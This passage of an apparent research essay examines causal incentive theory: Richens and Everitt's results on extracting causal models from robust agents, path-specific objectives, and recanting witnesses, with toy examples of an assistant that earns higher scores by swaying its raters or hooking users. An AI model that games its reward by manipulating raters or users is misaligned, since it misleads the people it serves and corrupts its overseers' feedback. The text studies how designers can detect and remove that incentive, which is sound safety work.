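If training reinforces whatever scored well, the true causal structure affects what the system learns. A system that tries B gets a 2 and learns to repeat it, even if neither it nor its designer knows that B works by persuasion. If the system instead plans with its own causal model, that model determines what it does. A planner that believes raters always stay neutral expects 1 for A and 0 for B, so it gives A. A planner that wrongly believes its raters are easy to sway gives B and gets a 0.

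Suppose a developer tells the system that an expert has warned today's raters about B. A system that has learned only that B scores 2 keeps giving B, while one that has learned why B scores 2 switches to A. Adapting well to such changes thus seems to require causal knowledge, and *Robust agents learn causal world models* (Richens and Everitt, 2024) proves a general result of this kind.

They consider a single decision, a known utility function and an environment whose variables influence each other according to an unknown graph. The agent must perform well after any *local intervention*, which changes a variable by a rule that ignores the other variables, such as fixing its value or flipping it. It must also cope with random mixtures of such interventions. The agent knows which change has occurred but cannot retrain. The theorem then has two further assumptions:

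- The best policy depends on the probabilities in the environment, so that there is something to adapt to.
- The decision does not influence the utility by way of the environment. Richens and Everitt call such tasks *unmediated*.

If the agent acts optimally after every such intervention, one can use its policies to recover the whole causal graph over the variables that affect the utility, along with their probabilities. The only exceptions are finely tuned cases, such as when a variable changes the spread of the utility but never its average.

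The proof relies on finding the point at which the agent's decision changes. Suppose, for example, that an assistant chooses between a plain explanation and a technical one without knowing anything about the individual user. It gets a reward of 1 if the explanation suits the user's level and 0 otherwise. An observer who wants to learn the share $p$ of users who are experts tells the assistant that an intervention will turn the user into an expert with probability $q$. The share of experts is then $p + (1-p)q$, and the best explanation changes from plain to technical when this reaches one half. If the assistant switches at $q = 0.375$, then $p$ must be 0.2.

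To learn whether a user's job affects their expertise, the observer can tell the assistant that every user is now a doctor and find the switching point again. If the switching point has moved, job has a causal effect on expertise.

Richens and Everitt extend the result to agents that are only approximately optimal. If the assistant's choice can be up to 0.05 worse than the best one, it can switch anywhere between about 0.34 and 0.41, so the observer can conclude only that $p$ is between 16% and 24%. The error grows in proportion to the loss when the loss is small, and weak causal links may go undetected. Richens and Everitt also prove the converse, that an approximately correct causal model is enough to find approximately optimal policies.

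They use the theorem to answer critics who think causal models are too hard to learn for causal safety methods to be practical. They argue that a sufficiently capable agent must already have learned a causal model, and that one can extract it. They demonstrated the extraction on randomly generated environments with two hidden yes-or-no variables.

This answer has several gaps when the influence is on people. The response a rater reads changes the rater, and the rater's state affects the score, so the task is mediated and the theorem does not cover it. Richens and Everitt expect the result to extend to such tasks, because the assumption that tasks are unmediated mainly simplifies the proofs. A later paper, *Agents robust to distribution shifts learn causal world models even under mediation*, claims this extension in its title. *Planning under Distribution Shifts with Causal POMDPs* (2026)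 cites both papers but starts from a causal model, which a planner uses to infer both the current state and which change has occurred.

The theorem also recovers only the variables that affect the utility. With a frozen reward model, the current reader's beliefs do not affect the predicted score, so even a perfectly robust agent need not know anything about them. An extracted model would therefore be least informative about side effects on people, which remain after the incentive is gone. Richens and Everitt also acknowledge that an agent cannot learn what its training data do not reveal. An agent that has only seen B sway its readers is in the same position as the designer with two diagrams that fit equally well.

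A second theorem does cover actions that change the world. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, study agents that can pursue many different goals made up of a sequence of steps. Their method offers the agent a choice between two incompatible goals, and the choice reveals which one is easier to achieve. Suppose an action leads to some outcome with true probability $P$, the agent can handle goals with up to $n$ steps, and its chance of success is never worse than $1-\delta$ times the best possible. The estimate $\hat P$ recovered from its choices then satisfies

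$$|\hat P - P| \le \sqrt{\frac{2P(1-P)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}.$$

With $n = 101$ and $\delta = 0.1$, the estimate of a 50% chance is off by at most about 7 percentage points. For a 1% chance, the bound is about 1.5 points, which is larger than the chance itself. So even when an agent is very competent, its behaviour may not show whether a reply harms one user in a hundred or none.

The assumptions are also unrealistic for agents that interact with people. The agent must see the full state of its environment, the probabilities must stay the same over time, and every state must be reachable from every other. An assistant does not see what its user believes, and a user who has learned a secret cannot unlearn it. Richens and colleagues also prove that no useful model can be recovered from even an optimal policy if the agent optimizes only the immediate result of its next action. Training that credits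 each reply only with its immediate score avoids some incentives to influence people, but it may also produce systems from which designers can learn little about that influence.

### What a path-specific objective needs besides the graph

Ruling out an incentive requires only a causal diagram with the correct arrows. Computing a path-specific objective also requires the score that an answer would get from a person in the baseline state. For example, it requires the 0 that a neutral rater would give B, even though no neutral rater ever reads B.

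When the objective removes only the arrow from the answer to the person's state, experiments can supply the average. Let $d$ be the answer to be scored, $\bar d$ the baseline answer and $H$ the person's state. If the noise terms are independent, then

$$\mathbb{E}[U_{d,\,H_{\bar d}}] = \sum_h \mathbb{E}[U \mid do(D=d, H=h)]\; P(H=h \mid do(D=\bar d)).$$

One experiment gives people the baseline answer and records the states it produces. Another puts people in each state by some other means, shows them $d$ and records their scores. Suppose the baseline answer sways 20% of raters, and raters give B an average score of 2 if the experimenter sways them first and 0 if they are neutral. The objective then gives B 0.2 × 2 = 0.4.

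The independence assumption matters here, although the proof that a missing path rules out an incentive did not need it. Suppose the 20% whom the baseline answer sways are unusually trusting people, who would give B a 4 in the swayed state, while everyone else would give it 1.5. The average over all raters is still 2, so the experiments and the formula still give 0.4. But only the trusting raters are swayed after the baseline answer, so the correct score is 0.2 × 4 = 0.8. The formula would therefore rank a rival answer with a score of 0.6 above B, when it should rank below. *Graphical models for mediation analysis* (2018) gives a more general warning that estimates of path-specific effects depend on structural assumptions that often fail.

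The designer must also be able to observe the delicate state. Farquhar and colleagues point out that the agent need not see this state, but the designer then has to know it to compute the objective, which can be hard for something like a belief. A swayed rater may sincerely report having an open mind. Suppose B sways 80 of 100 raters, and 20 of those 80 describe themselves as neutral in a questionnaire, as do the 20 who really are. Together, these 40 raters give B an average of 1, whereas the truly neutral raters alone would give it 0. B's score now equals A's, so the objective no longer favours the accurate answer.

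### The recanting witness

Some path-specific effects can't be determined from experiments, however many the designer runs and however well the designer measures everything. *Identifiability of Path-Specific Effects* (Avin, Shpitser and Pearl, 2005) shows which ones. Its example is the AIDS drug AZT, which can cause pneumonia and headaches. Doctors treat the pneumonia with antibiotics and the headaches with painkillers. The drug, the pneumonia and both treatments affect survival directly, while the headaches affect it only through the painkillers.

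Suppose researchers want to know how AZT would affect survival if patients took the antibiotics they would have taken without it. Survival would then depend directly on whether the patient has pneumonia with AZT, and indirectly, through antibiotics, on whether the same patient would have had pneumonia without AZT. Answering the question requires knowing how often these two outcomes occur together in one patient, which researchers cannot observe because no patient both takes AZT and goes without it.

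The corresponding question about painkillers can be answered. Headaches affect survival only through painkillers, so the researchers can treat the headaches as if the patient had not taken AZT, without having to assign headaches two values at once.

Avin and colleagues call a variable like pneumonia a *recanting witness*, because it changes its story depending on which path is in question. A variable $R$ is one if it meets three conditions:

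1. A path that the analysis keeps leads from the cause to $R$.
2. A path that the analysis keeps leads from $R$ to the outcome.
3. Another path from $R$ to the outcome is one that the analysis removes.

Experiments can determine the effect if there is no recanting witness and the noise terms are independent, but not if there is a witness. The cause itself does not count as a witness, so removing only the arrow from the answer to the rater's state does not create one. In the earlier joke example, the rater's mood is a witness for the effect along the single path joke → mood → belief → score, because calculating that effect requires one value of mood for belief and another for score.

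The paper on path-specific objectives has a stray negation in its sentence on this condition. Farquhar and colleagues write that the effect is not identifiable if and only if there is *no* such variable, which is the reverse of the 2005 result. They apply the condition correctly in the next sentence, where they explain that the effect is not identifiable because a variable in their own diagram meets it.

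That variable is the robust state one step after the action. The objective keeps this state's direct effect on later rewards but removes its effect on the delicate state. Both effects are present in almost any interaction that lasts more than one step. Suppose an assistant can give a plain or a gripping reply, after which some users turn on notifications. Notifications increase a user's interest in the topic, which is the delicate state. The next day, the assistant scores 1 for each user who has both notifications on and the increased interest. The gripping reply also earns 0.1 immediately.

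Users come in three equally common types. Avin and colleagues use a pair of models with this pattern to prove their theorem.

| Type of user | Notifications after the plain reply | After the gripping reply, world 1 | After the gripping reply, world 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | On | Off | On |
| Second | Off | On | On |
| Third | Off | On | Off |

In both worlds, a third of users turn on notifications after the plain reply and two thirds after the gripping one. Every experiment has the same result in both, including those that switch notifications on or off or change users' interest directly. But a path-specific objective with the plain reply as its baseline combines users' notification settings after the gripping reply with the interest they would have had after the plain one.

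In world 1, no user has both, so the gripping reply scores 0.1. In world 2, the first type has both, so the gripping reply scores 0.1 + 0.33 = 0.43. The plain reply scores 0.33 in either world. The best reply therefore depends on which users would react to both replies, and the designer cannot learn this from any experiment. Showing both replies to the same user in turn would help only if the first had no lasting effect on the user, but these replies are a problem because they do have lasting effects.

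The difficulty depends on how the two effects combine. Avin and colleagues mention that the effect can be identified in linear models even with a recanting witness. If notifications and interest each added half a point independently of the other, the gripping reply would score 0.1 + 0.33 + 0.17 = 0.6 in both worlds, because only the averages would matter.

### What simulations and user models can supply

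Farquhar and colleagues calculate their objective in simulation, where this problem does not arise. A simulator's writer chooses its functions and noise, so they can run the same simulated user twice, with the same noise but a different reply, and combine the results as they like. The result is exact for the simulated users, but whether it holds for real ones depends on how the simulator pairs a user's reactions to the two replies.

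A model of users estimated from logs does not remove this dependence. It can learn that a third of users turn on notifications after one reply and two thirds after the other, but models of world 1 and world 2 fit those logs equally well. The designer decides between them, perhaps without noticing, by choosing how the model generates its random numbers. The same goes for a language model that plays the user. Rerunning it with the same random seed and a different reply produces a pair of reactions, but there is no evidence that a real person's reactions would be paired that way.

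The designer could assume, for example, that a user's reactions to the two replies are independent. Two ninths of users would then turn on notifications after both, and the gripping reply would score 0.32, just below the plain reply. But people who like notifications probably turn them on after either reply, which would bring the truth closer to world 2.

Farquhar and colleagues mention that milder assumptions may give bounds instead of a single number. Here, the averages alone imply that between zero and a third of users would have notifications on whichever reply they received, so the gripping reply scores between 0.1 and 0.43. A cautious designer could train on the lower end of the range and choose the plain reply.

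Another option is to ask a question that experiments can answer. *An Interventionist Approach to Mediation Analysis* (2020) develops a theory of mediation that does not combine different worlds in this way and whose claims can be tested in future randomised trials. Such a trial would vary separate components of the treatment. For a persuasive answer, experimenters might keep the facts, replace the confident tone, and see how the scores change. That change measures influence through the rater's state only if tone and facts affect the scores by separate routes. The paper proves that its approach remains closely linked to the one based on nested counterfactuals except when there is a recanting witness, so in those cases it answers a different question from the original one.

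As Farquhar and colleagues point out, an inaccurate estimate of the baseline state does not bring back the incentive, as long as the estimate does not depend on the action. The inaccuracy can still lead the assistant to the wrong reply. If a designer builds a simulator of world 2 but world 1 is the true one, the assistant learns to give the gripping reply, because the simulator gives that reply a score of 0.43 instead of the correct 0.1.
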